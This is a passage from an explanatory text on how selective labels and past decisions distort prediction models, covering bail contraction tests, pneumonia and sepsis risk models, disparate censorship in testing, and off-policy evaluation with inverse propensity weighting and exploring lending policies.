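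These replies provide good evidence that a model could choose which additional defendants to jail better than strict judges do. They are less convincing about releasing people whom even lenient judges detained, because nobody observed how those people would have behaved if released. The estimated reduction in jailing is therefore less certain than the improvement on strict judges.

A court that adopted the model might not see the simulated gains either, since judges can ignore its advice. Albright (2024) studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 50 percent in borderline cases, but some judges followed them more than others. Albright suggests that a lenient recommendation reduces the blame judges face if a released defendant later commits a violent crime.

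### Contraction, step by step

In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues turned the comparison between judges into a general test called contraction, which compares a model with a human decision-maker without guessing missing outcomes. They tried it on health care, insurance and criminal justice data.

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants. Suppose this judge released 900 of 1,000 people, and 135 of them failed to appear.
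2. Choose a stricter judge to compare with the model. Suppose this judge released 800 of 1,000 similar people, and 112 failed to appear.
3. Use the model to rank the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk.
4. Move the 100 riskiest from the released group to the jailed group, so that 800 remain released.
5. Count the failures among those 800. If 50 of the 100 people moved had failed to appear, 85 failures remain.

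The model and the stricter judge each release 800 people, but the model has 85 failures and the judge has 112. If 23 of the 40 riskiest people failed to appear, jailing those 40 would have matched the judge's 112. The stricter judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient one to get the same result.

The test can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, so it cannot show what would happen if a model released any of the 100 people that judge jailed. It is also unreliable if the most lenient judge handled few cases, and it fails if that judge was assigned easier cases.

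As Liu and colleagues explain, a judge may also set an amount of money as bail rather than simply release or detain the defendant, who may then stay in jail because they cannot pay it. A defendant's outcome can therefore be missing because of poverty rather than because the judge thought them dangerous. Contraction still compares the results of different judges' decisions, but a judge with a lower release rate wasn't necessarily more worried about risk.

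### Using expert agreement as a label

Contraction needs cases in which decision-makers disagree, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova proposed a way to use cases in which they agree. In New Hampshire, for example, people charged with murder may be ineligible for bail, so there is no data from any judge on how they would behave if released, and reweighting cannot help.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes a method that starts by training a model to predict the experts' decisions, which the log records even when it lacks the outcome. The analyst then finds cases in which experts would almost never have let anyone observe the outcome, such as defendants with less than a 5 percent chance of release. In those cases the analyst uses the experts' judgement as the outcome, and elsewhere uses real outcomes. In the bail example, the analyst would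 label the murder defendants as people who would misbehave if released.

The researchers tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 reports about 47,305 children from 2010 to 2014, with over 800 variables per report. The model predicted whether the authorities would place a child outside the home within 730 days, an outcome known only for investigated reports.

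On the real data, the extra labels made almost no difference to overall performance, because the method could use only reports that staff would predictably screen out, and these were rare. The researchers then altered the data so that staff investigated only reports with more than a 90 percent predicted chance of investigation, and the children in all other reports were safe. A model trained only on investigated reports did badly on these safe cases, but testing it only on investigated reports did not reveal the problem. Adding the experts' judgements fixed it, though the researchers had altered the data in a way that made those judgements correct.

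If experts agree because they share a prejudice, the method turns that prejudice into a label. Applied to the lender that refused everyone from one area, it would label all those applicants as defaults, which is how a bias survives in Rambachan and Roth's theory. The researchers recognised this danger and also suggested using the method as a check. If a model trained on outcomes disagrees with experts in cases where they are almost unanimous, either the model or the experts must be wrong, and someone should find out which.

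A fuller version, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), lets the analyst choose which kinds of agreement to trust. For example, hotline staff worry about many harms that never lead to a child's removal, so an analyst might use their agreement that a report needs investigating but not their agreement that it doesn't. Someone still has to decide whether the experts' judgements in the chosen cases are closer to the truth than the recorded outcomes. If they are, the method improves predictions of the broader harm.

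In settings such as admissions, human evaluations may be the only labels available. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) still train on those evaluations, but they describe each case by an explicit set of relevant criteria, which makes the model less able to learn from biased proxies. In their tests, this reduced differences between groups, and the people selected scored higher on measures of quality.

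### Later tests of bail models

Rambachan later estimated that at least 20 percent of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This supports Kleinberg and colleagues' claim that judges' decisions could be improved, although a judge who makes mistakes may still do better than a particular model.

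A randomised trial can test whether giving judges a model's advice helps them. D'Amour explains a method, developed by Ben-Michael and colleagues, for doing this without knowing what detained defendants would have done. Suppose 1,000 cases go to judges with the advice and 1,000 similar cases go to judges without it. Each group of judges releases 700 people, but 120 fail to appear in the group with advice and 140 in the group without it. Because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would fail to appear if released. The judges with advice must therefore have jailed about 20 more of these people, and about 20 fewer people who would have appeared. The method assumes that defendants behave the same way after a given decision, whether or not a model influenced it.

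Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to a real trial of a pretrial risk score and found that the score did not improve judges' decisions about cash bail. Replacing the judges with the score made the decisions worse. The score was a simple published formula, unlike Kleinberg and colleagues' model, so the two results do not contradict each other. But the gains in New York may not extend to the tools courts actually use.

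Some comparisons are possible even without a trial. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files, judges released 90 of them, and five of those released failed to appear. Even if all ten detained defendants would have failed to appear, that makes only 15 people, so a rule that jails everyone with that file must be wrong about at least 85. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* uses similar reasoning to look for replacement rules that are more accurate for two groups and do not widen the gap between their jailing rates, whatever the missing outcomes were. Applications to real data were still in development in October 2026.

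Evidence from New York also shows that bias reversal may help little in practice. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found that both a complex model and a simple regression discriminated against Black defendants, even though neither used race. Their later study of New York bail cases, *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), traced such discrimination to inputs that differ between people with the same chance of misconduct. Convictions are one such input, since they depend partly on past policing. Suppose Black defendants average half a conviction more than equally risky white defendants, and the model adds three points per conviction. Convictions then add 1.5 points to the gap between their scores.

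To measure these differences, the researchers needed to know how often defendants would misbehave if all of them, including those in jail, were released. They estimated this by again comparing judges. If misconduct among released defendants is 26 percent for judges who release 80 percent of people, 28 percent for those who release 85 percent and 30 percent for those who release 90 percent, extending the straight line through these points gives 34 percent for a judge who releases everyone.

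Arnold and colleagues found that a conventional model gave Black defendants scores 2.5 percentage points (8 percent) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. If judges had been stricter with Black defendants, bias reversal should have lowered those defendants' scores. The finding does not disprove Rambachan and Roth's theorem, because the gap might have been larger with fairer judges. But any reversal was too weak to cancel the bias in the inputs. The measure of misconduct included new arrests as well as missed court dates, so it might not account for bias in whom the police arrest.

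The researchers removed the gap by adjusting each input for the difference between equally risky Black and white defendants. In the example, they would subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's record before calculating the score. Using judges' leniency to correct for missing outcomes also made the new model more accurate, cutting its mean squared error by 12.1 percent. But the correction requires using each defendant's race, which a court might treat as illegal discrimination in itself.

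## Hospital records: treatment rules and doctors' suspicions inside risk scores

Unlike a court deciding on bail, a hospital sees an outcome for nearly every patient, but its own treatment has often changed that outcome. *From Static Risk to Dynamic Disease Trajectories* (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) warns that models trained on records of care can confuse the biology of a disease with clinicians' behaviour. A model can learn an old treatment rule from the outcomes the rule improved, and a doctor's suspicion from the tests and drugs the doctor ordered.

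### Why asthma appeared to protect pneumonia patients

In the mid-1990s, an American research project trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home, which is safer for them and cheaper. One model, a list of readable rules, included the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

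Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. On an ordinary ward, 20 percent of those with asthma would die, compared with 10 percent of the others. The doctors know that asthma is dangerous, so they send 900 of the patients with asthma to intensive care, which cuts their risk of dying to 5 percent.

| | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, intensive care | 900 | 45 | 5% |
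| Asthma, ordinary ward | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All patients with asthma | 1,000 | 65 | 6.5% |
| No asthma, ordinary ward | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

A model trained without data on which ward each patient went to estimates a risk of death of 6.5 percent for people with asthma and 10 percent for everyone else. If the hospital sends home anyone with a risk below 8 percent, it sends home everyone with asthma. Even if home care is as good as an ordinary ward, 200 of the next 1,000 patients with asthma will die instead of 65. As in the earlier example of the employment office's training course, the model learned the risk under the old policy.

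Using the model would have taken away the extra care that the old rule gave these patients. The bias reversal in police searches was similar, but it depended on missing outcomes. Here the hospital's records show exactly who died, so the error can occur even when labels are complete and correct.

Adding the treatment as an input might help. Among ward patients in the table, those with asthma die twice as often as the others, so a model with this input could rank the two groups correctly, but only if the 100 patients with asthma on the ward resemble the 900 in intensive care. If doctors kept only the mildest cases on the ward and just eight of them died, asthma would still look protective.

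Caruana and colleagues reanalysed 14,199 real cases with 46 inputs, none of which recorded whether a patient went to intensive care. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) add in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* that the database covered people admitted to 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. It therefore contained nobody treated at home, the option the model was supposed to recommend for some patients.

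Intensive care may only partly explain the lower risk of patients with asthma. Caruana notes in *Transparent ML* (2017), a set of talk slides, that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Those who do may arrive less ill, so part of their lower risk may be real when the hospital decides whether to admit them. The 46 inputs do not include the date symptoms began, so they cannot be used to separate the two explanations.

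The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers reasoned that if the readable rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the networks must have too. The researchers knew ways to correct a network for asthma but could not tell what else it had learned. If hospitals also treated pregnant women aggressively, for example, a network might have learned to recommend sending them home. The researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

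### How an additive model makes the rule visible

Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, the type that Amsterdam later chose for Smart Check. It calculates a patient's probability of death, *p*, from

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*₄₆(*x*₄₆)

where β sets the average risk and each *f* is a curve showing how much one input adds or subtracts. The computer builds each curve from many small decision trees, so the curve can take almost any shape. The model also had ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which a reader can view as coloured grids.

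Lengerich and colleagues estimate that a history of asthma lowered the odds of death by 20 percent in these records. That subtracts about 0.22 from the formula's total and lowers a risk of 10 percent to 8.2 percent. Apart from the listed pairs, an input has the same effect on everyone's total, so a doctor can see asthma's effect on one graph. In Rotterdam's 500 trees, by contrast, the effect of being a woman depended on a person's other answers.

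The additive model with pairs was easier to read than a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it was no less accurate here. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly above the random forest's 0.846.

In the graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds at 18 percent for lung disease and more than 30 percent for chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care. The researchers had found the asthma rule partly by luck. Nobody noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s because the readable rules happened not to include it, according to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of another talk by Caruana.

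Other graphs showed how staff had filled in the records. A heart rate of 0, recorded for 91 percent of patients, meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. A 0 meant the same for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that doctors measure to check the kidneys. The model predicted a lower risk for patients without this measurement, probably because doctors skip the test for people who look well. The model was therefore using doctors' impressions of patients, although no column recorded them.

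### What happens when someone deletes asthma

With an additive model, an analyst can set the asthma curve to zero after training, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. If the analyst instead deletes the asthma column and retrains, the model can learn the same effect from inputs correlated with asthma.

Suppose that 80 percent of the patients with asthma in the earlier table wheeze, compared with 20 percent of the others, and that wheezing does not itself affect survival. Then 1,000 patients wheeze, 800 with asthma and 200 without, and 72 of the 1,000 die. Among the 1,000 who do not wheeze, 93 die. A model trained without the asthma column will therefore predict a lower risk of death for patients who wheeze. It will underestimate the risk of most patients with asthma and also give a lower score to the 200 who wheeze but do not have asthma, much as the North branch model refused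 people from outside the district.

The wheezing figures are invented, but wheezing and chronic lung disease were both among the 46 inputs. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing an input and retraining will change the curves of any inputs correlated with it. Editing the input's curve after training avoids this. In the example, a model with both inputs would have assigned the whole effect to asthma and none to wheezing, so setting asthma's effect to zero would remove it completely.

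Even then, the model would give patients with asthma the same 10 percent risk as everyone else, although their risk on an ordinary ward is 20 percent. Someone has to get that figure from outside the records to redraw the curve correctly. The lower risks for chest pain and chronic lung disease also remain until someone edits those curves.

A lender can fill such a gap by approving some applicants at random, but Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising patients' care to collect cleaner data is usually unethical. This constraint also makes it harder to learn new treatment policies from intensive-care logs.

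### Steps at round numbers

Doctors often start a treatment when a test result passes a round number. Lengerich and colleagues look for traces of these thresholds in the curves of additive models. Illness usually gets worse gradually, so a sudden change in the risk of death, or a fall where the risk should rise, suggests that treatment changed at that point.

Suppose an untreated patient's risk of death is 3 percent multiplied by their score on some test, and treatment brings the risk to 12 percent whatever the score, so doctors should treat everyone who scores above 4. If they wait until 5, the observed risk climbs to almost 15 percent just below 5 and then drops to 12. Patients who score between 4 and 5 face a risk that treatment could have reduced. If doctors follow the threshold only loosely, the drop is gradual and the risk curve has a hump. If the threshold is exactly 4, the risk levels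 off at 12 percent without dropping, so a curve with no sudden drop does not prove that doctors had no rule.

One of the clearest humps in the risk curve involves creatinine, another waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. Lengerich and colleagues examined 76,540 hospitalizations from the most recent of three sets of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. The risk of death was highest for patients with creatinine between 3 and 5 milligrams per decilitre and fell sharply at much higher levels. Doctors' use of continuous dialysis, which filters the blood when the kidneys cannot, rose steeply at 3 and again at 6. The researchers infer that dialysis protected the sickest patients and that more people with lower levels might benefit from it.

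Dialysis explains the fall in risk at high creatinine levels better than it explains the peak. Dialysis use also jumped at 3, yet risk was highest just above that point. Patients with very high creatinine may also differ from the others. People who have been on regular dialysis for years can have high levels while otherwise stable, and some may enter intensive care for less deadly reasons than people whose kidneys have just failed.

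Sodium shows a similar pattern. The risk of death rose above the healthy range of 135 to 145 milliequivalents per litre but started to fall at 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Staff gave more water and electrolytes at the higher levels. A model that learned this curve would rank severe cases as safer than moderate ones, and a hospital that followed it could withhold treatment from the patients who need it most. The dip appeared in all three sets of records, which span three decades, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample.

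Jumps in risk at particular ages are harder to interpret. In the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues found small jumps at 67 and 86. They suggest retirement at around 65 may have changed people's activity, insurance or willingness to seek care early, which would be unrelated to a hospital's rules. Doctors may have treated patients over 85 differently, but the estimates at those ages were less certain. In the intensive-care records, jumps at 50, 55 and 60 faded in the newer data, while one at 80 persisted.

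If doctors do less for patients over a certain age, a model trained on their records will learn that those patients are more likely to die. The effect depends on how a hospital uses the model's risk score. If it admits people with high scores, older patients may get more care than before. If it uses high scores to decide who is beyond help, it will repeat the old rule and can cite the score as justification.

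Lengerich and colleagues acknowledge that some jumps may come from having few patients at certain values, and that only studies following new patients could prove what caused them. Curves built from decision trees also consist of small steps, so the researchers checked whether each jump fitted the data better than a slope. Their method is good at finding places where a treatment rule may have affected the records, but confirming that one did requires other evidence.

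### Sepsis alerts that follow the doctor

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software to warn staff about possible cases. In 2018 Epic, which supplies electronic health record systems, released a sepsis model that hundreds of American hospitals adopted. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert based on the order may give the doctor no new information.

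A hypothetical example shows how this affects the AUROC. Suppose 100 patients will develop sepsis and 900 will not. Before anyone meets the official criteria for sepsis, doctors order antibiotics for 40 of the 100 and 90 of the 900. A model that gives a high score to everyone with an order and a low score to everyone else has an AUROC of 0.65. If an evaluator counts only the scores from before the orders, every patient has the same score and the AUROC is 0.5.

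Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested an early version of Epic's sepsis model on data that included 3,766 hospitalizations with sepsis, 4.9 percent of the total. The AUROC was 0.62 when they used all predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria. It fell to 0.47 when they excluded predictions made after the first sign that clinicians were planning treatment. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reported that before doctors had ordered a blood culture, the model gave higher risk scores to only 53 percent of patients who got sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found that the model caught 14.7 percent of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of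 zero minutes.

The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 is not an exact measure of how much the model relied on doctors. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, explain that cutting off the later predictions also changes which patients and hours remain. Patients with sepsis tend to get sicker, so the excluded hours are often those when their vital signs were easiest to read. Some studies also judge a model by each patient's highest score. Cutting short the records of patients with sepsis then gives them fewer chances to reach a high score than patients whose whole stay counts, which can push the AUROC below 0.5. Still, the test shows that the model did not work before doctors acted, which is when a hospital needs an early warning.

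### Why the updated model barely fell

Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits, including emergency visits, at four American health systems. They compared its AUROC before patients met the sepsis criteria with its AUROC before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. (Doctors use lactate to judge how badly the body is coping, and cultures to look for infection.)

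| Health system | AUROC before sepsis criteria | AUROC before the first order | Median warning before the first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours |

The new model therefore has predictive value before doctors place these orders. But at a threshold that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The result also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because Epic considers the model unreliable for them. These patients made up 30 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan.

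*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, another 2026 study of the updated version, found little or no drop in AUROC before culture or antibiotic orders. Before the first lactate order, however, the AUROC fell to 0.75 under the same definition of sepsis. The model's inputs still include drugs, procedures and nurses' assessments, so it can use signs of concern that appear before a formal order. A lactate order is also a stronger sign of concern in hospitals where doctors request the test only when worried than in those where everyone gets it on arrival.

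Doctors' actions also affect the label. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the record showed organ damage, a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, but doctors never suspect it in 20 of them and so order no culture or antibiotics. A model that correctly flags all 100 is scored as having 20 false positives, while one that flags only the 80 doctors recognised gets a perfect score. As at St George's, a model tested against past judgements scores better by repeating them.

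The recorded time of sepsis can also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the criteria that many models use as their label. An alert that arrives four hours before the patient meets those criteria may therefore reach a doctor who would have started treatment three hours before the alert.

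### Predicting outcomes from the bill

*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how much a model can predict from what staff do. It used data from 42.9 million hospitalizations at 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The inputs were demographic details, information about the admission and everything the hospital charged for on the first day, such as scans, drugs and blood tests. The data contained no test results, vital signs or doctors' notes. The paper compared its models with published ones that had used full medical records from two hospitals.

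| Outcome | AUROC from first-day charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues call the results close, but the models with full records made less than half as many errors in predicting deaths. Given one patient who died and one who survived, a model with the charge data's AUROC of 0.89 ranks the two in the wrong order 11 times in 100, compared with 5 in 100 at the full records' 0.95. Part of the gap may come from timing, since the models with full records had 24 hours of data, while a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. had only half an hour of charges. The two sets of models also covered different hospitals and patients. The study shows that care activity alone can produce a high score, but not that a model with full records relies mainly on that activity.

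An earlier study found that patients with abnormal white blood cell counts were more likely to survive three years than patients whose counts were normal but came from tests at unusual times. A doctor who orders a blood test in the middle of the night is probably worried about the patient, so the timing of a test can predict survival better than its result.

This differs from data leakage, in which a model uses information that did not exist when it made its prediction. Suppose a doctor orders a blood culture at 10:30, the model scores the patient at 11:00, the laboratory reports the result the next day, and the hospital assigns a diagnosis code when the patient leaves. Using the result or the code in the 11:00 score would be leakage, but using the order would not, because it was already in the record. Yang and colleagues point out that an evaluator can remove leakage by restoring the record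 exactly as it stood at 11:00, but the record would still reflect the doctor's suspicion through the order.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the score is for. A hospital manager planning tomorrow's staffing needs to know how many patients will be very ill, and it does not matter if the prediction relies on what doctors already suspect. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also suggest using such models to give patients a prognosis or to measure how ill a whole ward is. A model of doctors' actions could also help find mistakes. If it predicts low risk from a patient's treatment but a separate model predicts high risk from the scan, someone should look at the scan again.

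The same signal can mislead a doctor deciding about one patient. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The risk score may stay high because the model has learned that patients who get this test often do badly. The doctor may then order more tests to find the cause of the high score, even though it reflects only the first order. The score can also fail at another hospital that orders the test for everybody, or in a department where nobody has yet thought to order it. Yang and colleagues recommend testing a model at the stage of care and in the hospital where staff will use it.

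### When untested patients count as healthy

Missing tests can distort a model in the other direction when untested patients count as healthy, as in the hospital datasets mentioned under credit scoring. The recorded label is *y* × *t*, where *y* is 1 if the person is ill and *t* is 1 if they were tested, so an ill but untested person gets a 0. Chang and Wiens call this "disparate censorship" when it happens more often in one group than in another, and they cite evidence that doctors test women too rarely for cardiovascular disease. A model trained on such records may recommend fewer tests for women, which would leave even more of their illness out of later records.

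Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women have the same symptoms, and 100 in each group have a disease. Doctors test 600 men and find 90 cases, but they test only 300 women and find 60.

| How the analyst treats untested people | Estimated rate in men | Estimated rate in women |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as healthy | 9% | 6% |
| Leaves them out | 15% | 20% |
| (True rate) | 10% | 10% |

Counting untested people as healthy makes women appear to be at lower risk than men. Leaving untested people out reverses the bias, as in the police searches, because doctors tested only the women who worried them most. Both estimates are wrong, and the choice between them determines which group the model favours.

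Chang and Wiens propose a method between the two. It first trains a model of illness on tested patients, and a second model that estimates everyone's chance of being tested. It then gives each untested person the predicted probability of illness as a temporary label, instead of a zero, and retrains the illness model. The retraining includes a penalty for untested people that grows with

−log(1 − *ŷ* × *t̂*)

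where *ŷ* is the estimated risk of illness and *t̂* is the estimated chance of a test. For someone with a 50 percent risk, this quantity is about 12 times as large if the chance of a test was 90 percent as it is if the chance was 10 percent. The method therefore lowers the estimates most for the kinds of people whom doctors usually test, and hardly changes them for people whom doctors usually overlook. It repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

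In simulations and in a sepsis task that combined real patient data with simulated testing rules, the method reduced the differences between groups without making the model worse at ranking patients. It assumes that, among patients with the same other characteristics, group membership affects who gets a test but not who is ill. If women actually had less heart disease than men with the same recorded symptoms, the method could overcorrect. It also provides no information about people who had no chance of a test.

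A hospital could check this directly by offering the test to a random sample of people whom doctors had not tested. In the example, 40 of the 700 untested women are ill, compared with 10 of the 400 untested men. Testing 200 people from each group would find about 11 cases among the women and 5 among the men. If the test is a simple blood draw, this carries far less risk than withholding intensive care from people with asthma to see how many would die.

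## Learning a better policy from logged decisions

A lender that suspects its old rule was too strict would want to know how a different policy would perform before adopting it. Off-policy learning evaluates or learns a new policy from a log of decisions made under another policy. This is difficult because the new policy would sometimes make decisions the institution never made, or made only for unusual people.

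### Reweighting past decisions

The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, the general form of the reweighting that some lenders use to account for refused applicants. It estimates the average result of a new policy as

*V* = (1/*n*) Σ *y* × *q*(*a* | *x*) / P(*a* | *x*)

where *n* is the number of cases in the log and *y* is the outcome, or reward, that followed each decision. P(*a* | *x*) is the probability of the logged decision under the logging policy, and *q*(*a* | *x*) is its probability under the new one. A decision that the new policy would make more often than the old one counts for more than one case. A decision it would never make counts for nothing.

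Suppose the lender that refused everyone from one district now receives 100 applications from there and approves 10 percent of them at random. Eight of the 10 borrowers repay. To evaluate a policy of approving everyone, the analyst sets *y* to 1 for a repaid loan and 0 otherwise. The new policy approves each applicant with probability 1, and the random selection did so with probability 0.1, so each approved applicant counts 10 times. The 90 refusals have a weight of zero. The estimated repayment rate is (8 × 10) / 100, or 80 percent.

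An analyst can use the same 10 loans to evaluate other policies. Suppose six of the borrowers had permanent jobs and all six repaid, while two of the other four did. Lending only to people with permanent jobs would then produce an estimated 60 repayments and no defaults, compared with 80 repayments and 20 defaults from lending to everyone. If a repayment earns $300 and a default costs $700, the narrower policy earns $18,000 and the broader one $10,000. But 10 loans are too few to show which policy is better, since eight repayments out of 10 are compatible with a true repayment rate anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. An analyst who tries many policies on the same 10 loans will also tend to pick one that did well partly by luck.

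If the lender had approved nobody, the weight for an approval would be 1 divided by 0, which is undefined. A program might not raise an error, though. It would give each of the 100 refusals a weight of zero, because the new policy refuses nobody, and return a value of zero. A manager could mistake that for a forecast that nobody would repay.

The positivity condition prevents this, but it only has to hold for decisions the new policy might make. A lender can learn a stricter policy without outcomes for the people it refused, because the new policy would refuse them too. For the same reason, contraction works only for stricter bail policies.

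### Rare decisions and hidden reasons

A very small chance of approval satisfies positivity but can still make the estimate useless. Suppose the lender gives each of the 100 applicants a 1 percent chance of approval, so that each approved applicant counts 100 times. It has a 37 percent chance of approving nobody, which makes the estimate zero. If it approves two people and both repay, the estimated repayment rate is 200 percent. The estimate would be correct on average over many such lotteries, but the lender runs only one.

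A common remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of cases. This would reduce the 200 percent estimate to 100 percent, which is possible but still based on two people. Analysts therefore also report the effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², where *w* is each case's weight. This is roughly the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative about that policy as the log.

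The problem is worse in medicine, where one patient's treatment involves many decisions and the weights for those decisions multiply. Suppose a treatment has 18 steps, and at each step doctors chose the new policy's only option half the time. A patient whose whole treatment matched the policy would have a weight of about 262,000, while a patient whose treatment differed at even one step would have a weight of zero.

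Unlike large weights, hidden reasons for past decisions don't show up in the calculation. Suppose 200 patients have identical charts, but half of them look sicker to the doctors, who give those patients a drug more often.

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looked worse | 80 | 24 (30%) | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Looked better | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
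| All patients | 100 | 25 (25%) | 100 | 16 (16%) |

The drug lowers the death rate in both groups. An analyst who has only the charts sees the last row, gives every patient a weight of two, and estimates that 25 percent would die if everyone got the drug and 16 percent if nobody did. The true figures are 17.5 and 25 percent, so a policy learned from this log would withhold a drug that saves lives. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) found a similar bias against aggressive treatment in policies learned from real sepsis records, because patients who received more of it were also more likely to die.

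No test of the data can rule out hidden reasons, and collecting more records of the same kind does not remove the error, as Gutman, Sheiba and colleagues (2025) explain in *From Observational Data to Clinical Recommendations*. They advise developers to watch how doctors work and find out what information they have when they decide. As in credit scoring, an analyst can also assume a limit on how much hidden reasons matter and calculate a range for the treatment's effect. If the range includes both benefit and harm, the system can withhold a recommendation. A lottery avoids the problem because chance decides who gets the treatment, regardless of what the doctor has noticed.

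### Why a fixed rule can hide its own mistakes

A deterministic policy, such as a strict cut-off, always makes the same decision on the same facts. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) proved that outcomes collected under a faulty deterministic policy may not be enough to find the best one. For example, two new policies might treat everyone outside the refused district identically, but one approves people from the district and the other refuses them. Both get the same score on the lender's log because it contains no repayment data from the district. A learner can therefore settle on the worse policy however many records it has.

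Another of their proofs, about repeated updates, assumes that the first policy refuses everyone the best policy would refuse, plus some people the best policy would accept. It also assumes that training never leads the lender to accept anyone it previously refused. This second assumption holds for some algorithms when the model makes no errors on its training data. For example, if a lender accepts only people with scores above 700 and they all repay, such an algorithm will keep refusing someone with a score of 690.

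The second assumption matters because many models do extrapolate. Kilbertus and colleagues used the distribution of American credit scores to simulate a bank that breaks even when 70 percent of its borrowers repay. The bank first chose borrowers using a cut-off score, then trained a model on their repayments and used the model from then on. Lenient cut-offs could lead to nearly optimal decisions, but cut-offs of 650 or more led to essentially useless ones, however much data the bank collected.

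Kilbertus and colleagues propose "exploring" policies, which give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. One version approves everyone above the model's line and approves the others with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

where *s* is the applicant's score, which is negative below the line. Someone with a score of −1 has a 27 percent chance, and someone with a score of −4 has a 1.8 percent chance. An approved applicant with a score of −4 would count about 56 times in an evaluation. The policy therefore satisfies positivity everywhere but learns slowly about the people whom the old rule rated worst.

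The researchers tested this in a simulation of parole decisions, using records of people charged with crimes in Broward County, Florida. A fixed rule did slightly better at first, but the exploring policies soon overtook it. After about 100 of the 200 rounds, they were also ahead in total, even counting their losses while learning, and they had smaller gaps in release rates between white people and others. The simulation treated the records as complete, although selective labels had probably affected them, and the method assumes the file contains every reason for the earlier decisions.

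### The cost of deciding by lot

In the lending example, the lottery earns the lender $1,000, because eight repayments bring in $2,400 and two defaults cost $1,400. If only four of the 10 borrowers had repaid, the lender would have lost $3,000, a limited price for finding out whether its rule was right. Keeping the old rule harms the 80 or so applicants who would have repaid, but the lender's accounts do not record that harm.

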